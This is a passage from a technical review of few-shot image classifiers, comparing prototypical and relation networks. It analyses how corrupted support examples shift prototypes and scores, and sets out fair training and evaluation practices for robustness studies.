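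The two measures are equally accurate after scaling, so someone choosing between them can give more weight to robustness. Cosine distance ignores the length of the prototype, but a very long support embedding can still determine the prototype's direction by dominating the average. Scaling each embedding to the same length before averaging would prevent that. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) found, in theory and in experiments, that variation in the length of feature vectors affects a prototype classifier's performance even on clean data. Transforming the features helped less as the number of shots grew.

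### Training with more classes than the test has

Vinyals and colleagues held that training should match testing, which implies 5-way training episodes for 5-way tests. Snell and colleagues found that training with more classes per episode worked better. The table gives accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, with the same number of shots in training and testing. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.7 to 0.8 percentage points.

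| Classes per training episode | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 48.3% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 68.2% |
| 30 | 49.4% | 66.8% |

Training with 20 classes instead of 5 adds more than two points in both columns. Beyond 10 classes, most of the differences are no larger than the uncertainty. Snell and colleagues guess that a harder training task forces the network to make finer distinctions. They also tested 20-way 1-shot tasks on Omniglot, where raising the number of training classes from 5 to 60 increased accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0%.

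"Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning" recommended using the same number of shots in training and testing. A network trained on 20-way 5-shot episodes scored 43.6% on 1-shot tasks, five points lower than one trained on 1-shot episodes.

### Whether training needs episodes

Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) questioned the use of episodes altogether in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*. An episode compares query images only with support images and wastes every other pair in the batch. With 20 classes, and 5 support images and 15 queries per class, the batch has 400 images. The episode uses 1,500 of the 3,800 pairs from the same class and 28,500 of the 76,000 pairs from different classes.

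They compared prototypical networks with a much older method, neighbourhood component analysis (NCA), which has no support or query sets. It draws an ordinary random batch and, for each image i, minimises

−log [ Σ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) over images j of the same class / Σ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) over all other images j ]

This is close to the prototypical loss but uses individual images instead of prototypes. After NCA training, Laenen and Bertinetto still classified test queries by the nearest class average. They used a deeper backbone (ResNet-12) than Snell and colleagues and tested each configuration on 30,000 episodes, which gives confidence intervals of about 0.1 points. CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet are two other few-shot datasets of everyday images.

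| 5-way accuracy, 1-shot / 5-shot | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical, Snell and colleagues' episodes | 59.8% / 75.4% | 69.9% / 84.0% | 65.8% / 81.3% |
| Prototypical, best episodes found | 61.3% / 77.8% | 70.4% / 84.6% | 66.9% / 82.2% |
| NCA, no episodes | 62.6% / 78.3% | 72.5% / 85.2% | 68.4% / 83.2% |

Training without episodes scored higher in every column, but only by 0.5 to 2 points over well-tuned episodic training. On miniImageNet, part of the margin may come from an extra layer that Laenen and Bertinetto used during NCA training. They report that the layer did not help prototypical networks.

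Two further experiments help to explain the result. In the first, training NCA on a random fraction of the pairs in each batch reduced its accuracy to about that of a prototypical network that used the same number of pairs. Episodes therefore seemed to work no better than discarding pairs at random. The second experiment changed one feature of the prototypical loss at a time. Training without prototypes lowered accuracy slightly, whereas merging the support and query sets raised it, so the division into two sets was the main cause of the prototypical network's lower accuracy.

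In Laenen and Bertinetto's experiments, prototypical networks trained on 5-shot episodes beat those trained on 1-shot episodes even in 1-shot tests, the opposite of what Snell and colleagues found. Laenen and Bertinetto used a different backbone, centred the embeddings and scaled them to unit length, so it's hard to say which change reversed the result.

These results cover only methods that compare embeddings without adapting any weights. They do not show whether MAML could be trained without episodes, since its outer loop needs queries to evaluate the inner loop's result. They do show that a prototypical network's classification rule can be used without its training method. Training the backbone required neither class averages nor episodes, but averages were still useful at test time. With the same NCA-trained backbone on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, choosing the nearest class average gave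 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for a vote among the nearest support examples. The effect of a corrupted support example on the average therefore matters for any classifier that uses class averages, however its backbone was trained.

### How one corrupted example moves a prototype

Suppose that a corruption moves the embedding of one support example by a vector d, from f(xⱼ) to f(xⱼ) + d. The other K − 1 embeddings stay the same, so the new prototype is

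c′ = (1/K) (Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + d) = c + d/K

At five shots, the prototype moves a fifth as far as the example, and at one shot it moves the same distance. Averaging reduces the effect but doesn't limit it, since moving the example by d = K(p − c) brings the prototype to any chosen point p. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove the same in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for networks of computers that average their gradients during training, where one faulty machine can make the average equal any vector. Statisticians have studied this weakness of the mean since the 1960s, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. *Learning Class-level Prototypes for Few-shot Learning* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers as a drawback of averaged prototypes.

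A prototype moves by the average of its examples' displacements. If all five examples of a class move by the same d, as they could under Tan and colleagues' attack, the prototype also moves by d. If one example per class is altered, as in Oldewage and colleagues' main test, every prototype can move, but only by a fifth of that example's displacement.

The effect on a query at z follows from the same formula. Its squared distance to the corrupted prototype changes by

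‖d‖²/K² − (2/K) d·(z − c)

The second term depends on the direction of the move and can make the model more likely to assign some queries to the class. But the first term is always positive and grows with the square of the distance moved, so a large enough move in any direction makes the model misclassify every query that belongs to the class. An attacker who only wants the model to fail on one class therefore doesn't have to move that class's average toward another class.

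The formula also shows when moving one example cannot change which of two prototypes is nearer to a query. The distance from z to a prototype changes by at most the distance the prototype moves. If z is nearer to prototype A than to prototype B, moving one example of either class by less than K(‖z − c_B‖ − ‖z − c_A‖) therefore cannot make B nearer. This limit is close to zero for queries near the boundary between the two classes.

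Methods that limit the weight of distant examples address this weakness. One example is the use of trimmed distances, described in the section on making predictions withstand a corrupted support set. However, five shots are very few for such methods. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) notes that the classic guarantees for robust averages assume a number of examples on the order of the number of dimensions divided by the square of the corrupted share. For 1,600 dimensions and one corrupted example in five, that is about 40,000 examples.

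### What a bounded pixel change can do to an embedding

The argument so far lets the embedding move freely. Under a perturbation bound, how far it can move depends on the backbone. If the backbone is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change δ to an image moves its embedding by at most L‖δ‖, then changing one of a class's K support images by δ moves the prototype by at most L‖δ‖/K. An ordinary backbone comes with no useful value of L.

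Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) built a backbone with a known L in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, scaled each copy's embedding to length 1 and averaged the embeddings. They proved that this average is L-Lipschitz with L = √(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.8 for σ = 1. With σ = 1, changing one support image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 moves a 5-shot prototype by at most 0.08.

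This guarantee is too loose to limit the attacks described earlier. If an attacker shifts all 21,168 colour values of a miniImageNet picture by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has a Euclidean length of about 4.6. The bound on the embedding is then about 3.6, which is more than 2, the largest possible distance between two averages of unit-length vectors.

Pautov and colleagues applied their method only to changed queries and kept the prototypes clean. They divided the distance from a query's embedding to the nearest boundary by L to obtain a safe radius for the image. Their printed formula for this distance wrongly divides by twice the squared distance between the prototypes instead of twice the distance. When the prototypes are less than 1 apart, which is possible with unit-length embeddings, the printed formula overstates the safe radius.

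Scaling embeddings to unit length limits the damage even without smoothing. Corrupting an image can then move its embedding by at most 2, so one corrupted image can shift a 5-shot prototype by at most 0.4. Laenen and Bertinetto scaled their embeddings this way because it improved clean accuracy. The limit is still loose, since the prototypes themselves are at most 2 apart. With one shot, the limit rises to 2 and rules out no possible shift.

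### The running example under prototypical networks

In the task with one-number embeddings, each class has three support examples, so a prototype moves a third as far as the corrupted example. The boundary lies halfway between the two prototypes.

| | Clean | Corruption 1 | Corruption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A's third example | 2 | −10 | 22 |
| Prototype of A | 1 | −3 | 7.67 |
| Prototype of B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
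| Squared distance from the query at 2.5 to A | 2.25 | 30.25 | 26.7 |
| Squared distance from the query at 2.5 to B | 20.25 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| Boundary | 4 | 2 | 7.33 |
| Label for the query | A | B | B |

Both corruptions change the query's label to B. Corruption 1 moves A's prototype away from the data, which shifts the boundary from 4 to 2. Only inputs between 2 and 4 switch from A to B, so A's clean examples at 0 and 1 are still classified as A. Corruption 2 moves A's prototype past B's, which reverses the classes on either side of the boundary. Inputs below 7.33 now go to B, including A's clean examples, and inputs above 7.33 go to A, including B's example at 8.

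The classifier's confidence gives no warning. The softmax assigns B a probability of 99.995% under corruption 1 and 99.8% under corruption 2.

The query keeps its correct label as long as A's third example stays between −7 and 20. Mislabeling that example has a much milder effect than either corruption. If it stays at 2 but is labeled B, the prototypes are 0.5 and 5.75, the boundary moves to 3.125, and the query is still classified as A.

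Averaging causes the damage. Matching networks (Vinyals et al.) instead weight each support example's label by how close the example is to the query. With squared Euclidean distances, they would label the query A under both corruptions, since an example at −10 or 22 is so far away that it gets almost no weight. But they can fail when a corrupted example lies close to the query. If A's third example moved to 9.5, they would label a class B query at 9 as A, while a prototypical network would still label it B.

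Under corruption 1, the one-step gradient learner from the previous section kept the query in A because its boundary stayed at 4, whereas the prototypical network's boundary moves with the midpoint between the prototypes. Adding a trainable offset that starts at zero to the gradient learner wouldn't change this after one step, because the offset's gradient is zero when the classes have equally many examples. Corruption 1 therefore harms the prototypical network but not the gradient learner, so a detector tuned only on corruptions that hurt the gradient learner could miss it.

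## Relation networks: comparing queries with a learned scoring network

A relation network pairs a query with each class and passes each pair through a second neural network, which scores how well the two match. The query gets the label of the highest-scoring class. Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) presented the method in *Learning to Compare* as a step beyond prototypical networks. It still compares embeddings, but replaces the fixed distance with the second network, which is trained together with the backbone. Neither network changes at test time, so a new task needs no gradient steps.

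### From a pair of images to a relation score

The backbone has four convolutional blocks, each with 64 filters of size 3 × 3, batch normalisation and a ReLU. Only the first two blocks shrink the image, using max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. An 84 × 84 image becomes a feature map of roughly 20 × 20 positions, each with 64 values called channels. This embedding keeps much more of the image's layout than the 1,600-number embedding of a prototypical network.

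Let M_k be the feature map of class k and f(x) that of the query. The network stacks the two along the channel dimension, which gives 128 channels at each position, and the relation module R computes the relation score

s_k(x) = R([M_k, f(x)])

| Step in the relation module | Output for a miniImageNet pair |
|---|---|
| Input: the two stacked maps | 128 channels |
| 3 × 3 convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, 2 × 2 max-pooling | 64 channels |
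| The same again | 64 channels of 3 × 3 positions, or 576 numbers |
| Fully connected layer with ReLU | 8 numbers |
| Fully connected layer with sigmoid | 1 score between 0 and 1 |

Excluding biases and normalisation parameters, these layers have about 115,000 weights, slightly more than the backbone's 112,000. About half of the classifier's learned weights are therefore used for comparison.

Stacking places features from the same position in the two images side by side. The first convolution computes weighted sums of the values from both images within a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and later layers can learn to detect whether those values agree. If a bird is on the left in one image and on the right in the other, the first layer does not combine the bird's features from the two images.

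A 5-way task requires five passes through the relation module for each query. A leave-one-out check, which scores each of 25 support images against the five classes, requires 125 passes. The check can reuse the stored embeddings, as it can with a prototypical network, so it takes far less computation than adapting MAML 25 times.

### The squared-error loss

During meta-training, the target score is 1 if the query belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. The loss adds up the squared errors over all queries x_j, with labels y_j, and all classes k:

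J = Σⱼ Σₖ (s_k(x_j) − 1[y_j = k])²

The term in square brackets is 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that squared error is an unusual choice for targets of 0 and 1, which suggest classification. They justify it by treating the prediction of relation scores as a regression problem, even though the training data include only the two extreme scores.

The score that minimises the expected squared error is the probability that the pair matches. A module that has learned nothing about the images should therefore output 0.2 for every pair in a 5-way task, since one pair in five matches. The loss treats each pair separately, so the five scores need not add up to 1. A query can therefore score low with every class, which is impossible with a softmax over distances because its outputs always add up to 1.

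Some implementations lose this property. Chen and colleagues replaced the squared error with a softmax to speed up training. Their relation network reached 49.3% on 1-shot and 66.6% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, close to the 50.4% and 65.3% in "Learning to Compare". *RelationNet2* (Zhang, Qiang and colleagues, 2018), a successor by a team that included Sung, also used cross-entropy. A detector that treats low scores for all classes as a warning has to account for the training loss.

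### Summing or averaging several shots

With one shot, M_k is the feature map of the only support image. With more, Sung and colleagues add the maps of the class's K support images element by element:

M_k = Σⱼ f(xⱼ)

Each query therefore gets C scores, regardless of the number of shots. Zhang and colleagues average the maps instead, dividing the sum by K. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) also averages them.

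One corrupted image changes the sum of a class's K support embeddings K times as much as it changes their average, which prototypical networks use. The sum is also K times as large, so the relative change is the same. A relation module trained on five-shot sums can learn to divide them by five, and summing alone should then make it no more vulnerable than averaging.

The choice between summing and averaging matters more when the number of examples changes. Removing one of five clean images shrinks the sum by about a fifth, which may change the scores from a module trained only on sums of five maps, even though the remaining images are clean. The average stays about the same size. Averaging is therefore safer for leave-one-out checks, or any defence that discards suspicious examples, provided the classifier was also trained with averages.

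### The visual-reasoning model of the same name

An earlier model is also called a relation network, and both papers abbreviate the name to RN. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built it to answer questions about a scene, such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder. It computes

RN(O) = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

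Here O is a set of objects, the sum runs over all pairs of them, and f and g are small neural networks. For pictures, each object is one position in the feature map of a single image, and g also receives an encoding of the question. On CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes, the model answered 95.5% of questions correctly, while people answered 92.6% correctly.

Sung and colleagues describe their comparison network as in the style of Santoro and colleagues' model, among others. But that model compares parts of one image and merges the comparisons into one answer, whereas the few-shot network compares a query with each class and keeps the scores separate. The earlier model has no support set, so results on its robustness don't apply to support poisoning.

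### The argument for learning the comparison

Euclidean and cosine distances compare two embeddings component by component, so the backbone must place images of the same class close together. If it does this badly, a fixed distance cannot correct for it. Sung and colleagues argue that a learned comparison relies less on the backbone, because the relation module can learn more complicated patterns of matching and mismatching features.

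"Learning to Compare: Relation Network for Few-Shot Learning" illustrates the advantage of a learned comparison with an artificial problem. It fixes one query as a point in the plane and marks every other point as a match or a mismatch, in a pattern that closeness to the query does not explain. The relation module learns this pattern, but a Mahalanobis metric, which stretches and rotates the plane before measuring distance, fails to reproduce it, even after a small network with two hidden layers has re-embedded the points.

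The example was built for this purpose, and it concerns what small networks learn in practice. In principle, a flexible enough backbone could map all images of a class to the same point, and any distance would then work. Sung and colleagues also plot real Omniglot characters for two queries. The matching characters are not the query's nearest neighbours in the plot of the embeddings, but matching and mismatching pairs separate cleanly in the last hidden layer of the relation module. These plots are weaker evidence than they look, because reducing many dimensions to two can mix groups that are well apart in the full space. The backbone was also trained with a relation module, so nothing in its training required it to put matching images close together.

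The accuracy figures in "Learning to Compare" support the argument mainly for 1-shot tasks. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, the relation network reached 97.6%, compared with 96.0% for prototypical networks. On 1-shot miniImageNet, Sung and colleagues point out that prototypical networks scored only 46.1% when trained on 5-way episodes, as the relation network was. That is about four points below the relation network's score. With five shots, the relation network scored 65.3%, no better than the 65.8% that Snell and colleagues reported for prototypical networks with 5-way training.

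Chen and colleagues compared the two methods with the same code, 5-way training episodes and several backbones. Conv-4 is the usual four-layer network, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are much deeper. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.5 to ±1 points.

| 5-way accuracy, relation / prototypical | Conv-4 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 49.3% / 44.4% | 52.5% / 54.2% | 51.7% / 53.9% |
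| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 66.6% / 64.2% | 69.8% / 73.7% | 69.6% / 74.7% |
| CUB, 1-shot | 62.3% / 50.5% | 68.6% / 73.0% | 69.7% / 72.9% |
| CUB, 5-shot | 77.8% / 76.4% | 84.1% / 86.6% | 83.2% / 87.9% |

The relation network leads in every row with the shallow backbone but in none with the deep ones. *Learning to Compare Relation* (2020) also reports prototypical networks ahead with a pretrained ResNet-12. The reversal fits Sung and colleagues' reasoning, because Chen and colleagues found that deeper backbones produce more compact classes, which leaves less for a learned comparison to correct. Part of the lead with Conv-4 comes from training on 5-way episodes. When Chen and colleagues trained the prototypical network on 20-way episodes instead, it reached 66.7% on 5-shot miniImageNet, matching the relation network.

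The lead also depended on the number of classes in each test task. With Conv-4 and 5-way training, the relation network was 2.4 points ahead on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks but about one point behind on 10-way and 20-way tasks.

Some later work still found a learned comparison useful. *Memory-Augmented Relation Network for Few-Shot Learning* (2020) reports that a relation module outperformed plain Euclidean distance within its model. That module receives the difference between two embeddings instead of the stacked pair, so comparing any image with itself gives an input of zero and always the same score. Sung and colleagues' design doesn't guarantee this, and swapping the two images could also change the score. They report that their trained network was nevertheless almost symmetric and scored images as similar to themselves, but the design doesn't ensure that this also holds for a corrupted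 image.

### How a corrupted support example changes the score

A corrupted example changes the pooled map M_k, just as it changes a prototype. If the new map resembles the feature maps of another class, queries from that class may score higher with class k, and queries from class k may score lower. As with prototypical networks, the scores of the other classes stay the same if batch normalisation uses fixed statistics. But the relation module has its own batch normalisation layers, and if these use the current batch's statistics, one corrupted class map can also alter the scores of clean pairs.

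The corruption can also give the relation module an input unlike any it received in training. Training constrains the module's scores only for pairs like those in the training episodes. For other pairs, the score may be high or low for reasons unrelated to similarity, so the module could assign queries from every class to the one whose class map is distorted. In prototypical networks, by contrast, the score depends on Euclidean distance, so a prototype that moves far enough away loses all its queries.

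For a prototypical network, a query's distances to the prototypes show how far a prototype can move without changing the query's predicted class. A similar guarantee for a relation network requires a limit on how fast the score changes with the class map, and ordinary training does not provide a useful one. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through both the backbone and the relation module to search for class maps that make the module score queries wrongly. A detector that measures only distances between embeddings could miss this attack, because a small shift in the embedding might change the score a lot.

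It is less certain that relation modules fail on unfamiliar inputs. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation*, suggest that a comparison function may overfit to the features of the image collections it trained on. Their relation network, trained on miniImageNet, had a 5-shot accuracy of 71.0% on miniImageNet, 57.8% on CUB and 37.3% on pictures of cars. When they randomly rescaled and shifted the backbone's feature channels during training, to expose the comparison function to more varied inputs, accuracy rose by one to three points on the four unfamiliar collections they tested. But it also rose by 2.8 points on miniImageNet, so the random changes may just have reduced overfitting in general.

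Chen and colleagues did not find that a learned comparison loses more accuracy under such a change. With a ResNet-18 trained on miniImageNet, five-shot accuracy was 12.1 points lower on CUB than on miniImageNet for the relation network and 11.7 points lower for the prototypical network. They also trained both methods with Conv-4 on Omniglot without its Latin characters and tested them on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. One-shot accuracy was 75.6% for the relation network and 70.4% for the prototypical network.

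These experiments are only an analogy for corrupted support sets, because a new image collection changes the features of both the support images and the queries, whereas a corrupted support example changes only the class features in the pair. Direct measurements are in the section on testing the baselines with adversarially perturbed support images, and detector scores are in the section on detecting an adversarial support set before it is used.

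### The running example under relation networks

A hand-written score can stand in for the relation module in the task with one-number embeddings. If c is the average of a class's support embeddings and q is the query, let the score be

s(c, q) = 1/(1 + (c − q)²)

The hand-written score equals 1 when the query lies on the class average and falls towards 0 with distance. Using sums instead of averages would put class A at 3 and class B at 21, so a query at 7, the centre of B, would score higher with A. The example uses averages because the hand-written score cannot correct for this error, which a learned module could.

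| | Clean | Corruption 1 | Corruption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A's third example | 2 | −10 | 22 |
| Average of A | 1 | −3 | 7.67 |
| Average of B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Score of the query at 2.5 with A | 0.308 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Score of the query at 2.5 with B | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Label for the query | A | B | B |

B's score never changes. It wins under both corruptions because A's score falls below it.

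The labels match those of the prototypical network, as they would for any score that depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. Class A then scores higher than class B exactly when A's average is nearer to the query, so the boundaries are also the same.

The size of the score does add information. Under either corruption, the query's winning score is only 0.047, while on clean data every query between 0 and 8 has a winning score of at least 0.1. The prototypical network's softmax gave the same wrong answers with more than 99% confidence. However, corruption lowers the winning score this way only for some queries. Under corruption 1, a query at 7 still scores a perfect 1 with B.

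A learned score need not fall as distance grows. Suppose all class averages in training lay between 0 and 8, and the module learned to replace any average below 0 with 0 and any above 8 with 8, which takes only two ReLU units. Under corruption 1, the module would replace A's average of −3 with 0, so the query would score 0.138 with A and still be labelled correctly.

Another module might output 0.9 for every query whenever the class average is below −1. Under corruption 1, it would also assign the query to A, but it would misclassify B's examples at 6 and 8 as A because they score only 0.5 with B. The prototypical network would still label both examples correctly.

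Both modules give exactly the same scores as the hand-written formula when class averages are between 0 and 8, so accuracy on training data in that range could not distinguish them. Under corruption 2, A's average is 7.67, which is within that range. Both modules would label the query B, and a check for unusual class averages would not detect the corruption.

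## Training the three baselines so that their results can be compared

Two classifiers may lose different amounts of accuracy on the same corrupted support set because they use the support set differently, or because one has a deeper backbone, larger input images or longer training. Such choices can change clean accuracy by ten points or more, so anyone comparing MAML, prototypical networks and relation networks has to keep them the same across all three before running any attack.

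### The original scores

The table gives 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet from the papers that introduced the three methods, with 95% confidence intervals. These are results of 2017 and 2018. (The relation network paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018.)

| | Year | Classes per training episode | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 2017 | 5 | 48.7% ± 1.8 | 63.1% ± 0.9 |
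| Prototypical network | 2017 | 30 for 1-shot, 20 for 5-shot | 49.4% ± 0.8 | 68.2% ± 0.7 |
| Relation network | 2018 | 5 | 50.4% ± 0.8 | 65.3% ± 0.7 |

The 1-shot intervals all overlap, so these results don't establish a ranking. With five shots, the prototypical network leads the relation network by 2.9 points, but this lead disappears when the prototypical network also trains on 5-way episodes.

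Scores copied from earlier papers also need checking. *Memory-Augmented Relation Network for Few-Shot Learning* lists the relation network at 51.4% and 67.1%, 0.9 and 1.8 points above the scores Sung and colleagues reported.

All three scores come from four-layer backbones and are low by later standards. Laenen and Bertinetto's prototypical network with a ResNet-12 reached about 78% on 5-shot tasks. Testing an attack or detector only on the 2017 networks therefore doesn't show how it performs on stronger classifiers.

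### Plain fine-tuning and deeper backbones

Chen and colleagues trained all three methods with the same optimiser, the same learning rate and the same random crops, flips and colour changes. They also compared the three methods with plain fine-tuning, which trains an ordinary classifier on the 64 meta-training classes without episodes. Fine-tuning then freezes the backbone and fits a new linear head to the support set in 100 small gradient steps. A second version replaces the linear head with one that scores each class by the cosine similarity between the query's features and a learned weight vector for that class. These weight vectors play much the same role as prototypes, but they are learned by gradient descent rather than computed by averaging.

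| 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet | Conv-4 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML (first-order) | 62.7% | 66.6% | 65.9% |
| Prototypical network | 64.2% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Relation network | 66.6% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning, linear head | 62.5% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning, cosine head | 66.4% | 75.9% | 76.2% |

With either ResNet, fine-tuning with a cosine head beats all three baselines. Earlier papers had made fine-tuning look much worse than it is, partly because they left out data augmentation. Without augmentation, Chen and colleagues' linear version scored 54.5% with Conv-4 instead of 62.5%.

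The best-known conclusion of "A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification" is that deeper backbones shrink the differences between methods when the test classes resemble the training classes. For the five methods above and matching networks, the next table shows the gap between the best and the worst method in percentage points.

| Gap, Conv-4 / ResNet-34 | All six methods | MAML, prototypical and relation networks only |
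|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1-shot | 15.2 / 6.2 | 11.9 / 5.7 |
| CUB, 5-shot | 15.2 / 4.7 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 7.2 / 4.1 | 4.9 / 2.4 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 4.1 / 10.3 | 3.9 / 8.8 |

Across all six methods, the gap between methods shrinks on CUB as the backbone gets deeper, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the more compact classes that deeper backbones produce. On 5-shot miniImageNet, the gap more than doubles. Among the three baselines alone, it grows on 5-shot tasks in both datasets, so the choice of method still matters with a deep backbone in the 5-shot setting that most support-poisoning studies use.

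Image size also differs between the columns, with 84 × 84 pixels for Conv-4 and 224 × 224 for the ResNets. Methods within one column can still be compared, but the gain from left to right combines the effects of depth and image size.

Deeper networks don't always do better. *ABO-Med* (2026), a study of few-shot medical image classification, compared a four-layer network with three ResNets and a small vision transformer on three medical datasets. The four-layer network did best overall, with 86.8% on 5-shot tasks with cervical smear images. The paper suggests that medical classes differ in subtle textures, and that larger networks offer no advantage there with so few examples.

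### A backbone confound in a robustness study

Tan and colleagues' detector of poisoned support sets is one of the few tested on more than one type of few-shot classifier. They gave each classifier a different backbone. The table shows each classifier's clean 5-way 5-shot accuracy over 2,000 episodes, with intervals of less than half a point. The Cross-Attention Network, a later method, weights image regions before comparing them.

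| | Backbone | Image size | miniImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | ResNet-10 | 224 pixels | 72.7% | 84.2% |
| Prototypical network | 4 convolutional blocks | 96 pixels | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| Cross-Attention Network | ResNet-12 | 96 pixels | 78.7% | 89.0% |

On miniImageNet, the relation network is 6.5 points ahead of the prototypical network. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that most of this lead comes from the backbone. In their tests, the relation network led by 2.4 points when both methods used Conv-4 but trailed by 2.4 when both used ResNet-10. Tan and colleagues also put the relation network ahead on CUB, but in Chen and colleagues' tests with ResNet-10, the prototypical network scored 85.0% and the relation network 83.7%.

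Image size affects the attacks more directly. Tan and colleagues used the same perturbation bound for every classifier, at most 12/255 per pixel value in their strongest attack. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values and a 96-pixel image has 27,648, so an attack on the relation network could change 5.4 times as many values by the same amount. The largest possible change, measured as Euclidean distance, was 2.3 times as large. A difference in attack success between their relation and prototypical networks therefore can't be attributed to the comparison rule alone. The larger image size doesn't prove that the relation network was easier to attack, because the deeper backbone may respond differently to each change.

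Their results still show that support poisoning works on each of these classifiers as trained. Finding out which method is more robust would require running them all on the same backbones. Two backbones are better than one because the methods' ranking can change between them, and MAML gains little from depth. Using Conv-4 and ResNet-10 would make it possible to check the clean scores against those of Chen and colleagues.

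Even then, the match is imperfect, because a relation network's Conv-4 has fewer pooling layers and its relation module adds weights. Removing these differences would change the method, but a paper can list them.

### Classes, shots and training length

All three methods can train on 5-way episodes, and 5-way training suits MAML best if the tests are 5-way. MAML learns starting values for a head with a fixed number of outputs, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, a 5-way MAML can't classify 10 or 20 classes. Prototypical and relation networks don't have this limit. If a study also includes a prototypical network trained on 20-way episodes, its results should go in a separate row, since the extra classes raise accuracy. They also increase memory use, and with a deep backbone, the 400 images of a typical 20-way 5-shot episode may not fit on a graphics card.

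A study of detectors should match the number of shots in training and testing, as Snell and colleagues recommend, and should also measure clean accuracy with one shot fewer. If a detector discards one of five examples, the four-shot clean accuracy shows how much of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from having fewer examples and how much from corruption the detector missed.

Training all three baselines for the same number of episodes can put those that converge slowly at a disadvantage. In *ALPINE*, Yadav (2026) trained small versions of all three for 250 episodes, to compare them with a compact new design under the same limit. On 5-shot miniImageNet, the prototypical network reached 48.8%, the relation network 38.2% and MAML 30.9%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with up to 40,000 episodes, the relation network came first among the three. Training length is not the only difference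 between the studies, since Yadav's networks have fewer than 50,000 weights, but he does state that his MAML had not converged.

It is fairer to set a generous maximum number of training episodes for each method and keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. For 5-shot miniImageNet with Conv-4, Chen and colleagues kept the prototypical network after 24,600 episodes, MAML after 36,700 and the relation network after 37,100. All methods should use the same clean validation sets.

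### Test episodes, confidence intervals and seeds

Accuracy varies a lot between test episodes because some sets of five classes are harder to tell apart than others. If s is the standard deviation of accuracy across n episodes, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 · s / √n

on either side of the mean. The intervals from Chen and colleagues (600 episodes) and Tan and colleagues (2,000) both imply an s of about 9 points for 5-shot miniImageNet. With 600 episodes, the interval is therefore ±0.7 points, and a difference between two classifiers has to exceed about 1 point to stand out if each one has its own random episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the interval shrinks to less than ±0.2.

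Testing every classifier on the same episodes improves the comparison with little extra compute. A study can then average the per-episode differences in accuracy between classifiers, which removes much of the variation due to hard classes. The same method works for comparing clean and corrupted versions of one support set.

The number of queries also matters. MAML's original 1-shot interval is more than twice as wide as the prototypical network's, although Sung and colleagues list both results as averages over 600 episodes. Testing with only one query per class would produce an interval about as wide as MAML's, but the width alone doesn't prove that this was the cause.

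These intervals cover only the choice of test episodes. They don't measure how much the classifier would change if it were trained again from different random values. Over Yadav's five training runs, the standard deviation of the relation network's 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 2.5 points, against 0.6 for the prototypical network. Five runs are also too few for the signed-rank test he used to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if one method wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. With six runs, it could be as low as 0.031.

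### Batch statistics at test time

All three original backbones use batch normalisation, so queries can depend on each other in the other two methods too, as described for MAML. Sung and colleagues, for example, put 15 queries per class in one batch.

Running averages saved during training avoid this for prototypical and relation networks but don't work for MAML. One option is therefore to use support-set statistics for all three methods in the main comparison, then repeat the tests of prototypical and relation networks with running averages. Any extra damage with support-set statistics would be the part that passes through normalisation.

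Under any scheme, researchers can test whether a classifier uses information from other queries by classifying the same queries in one batch and then one at a time. It does if any label changes in a way that rounding error can't explain.

### What counts as pre-training

"Pre-training" can refer to several procedures. Tan and colleagues first trained the backbones of their relation and prototypical networks as ordinary classifiers on the meta-training classes, then continued with episodes. Other studies start from a network trained on ImageNet. This is a mistake for miniImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet, because the network may have already trained on the supposedly new classes.

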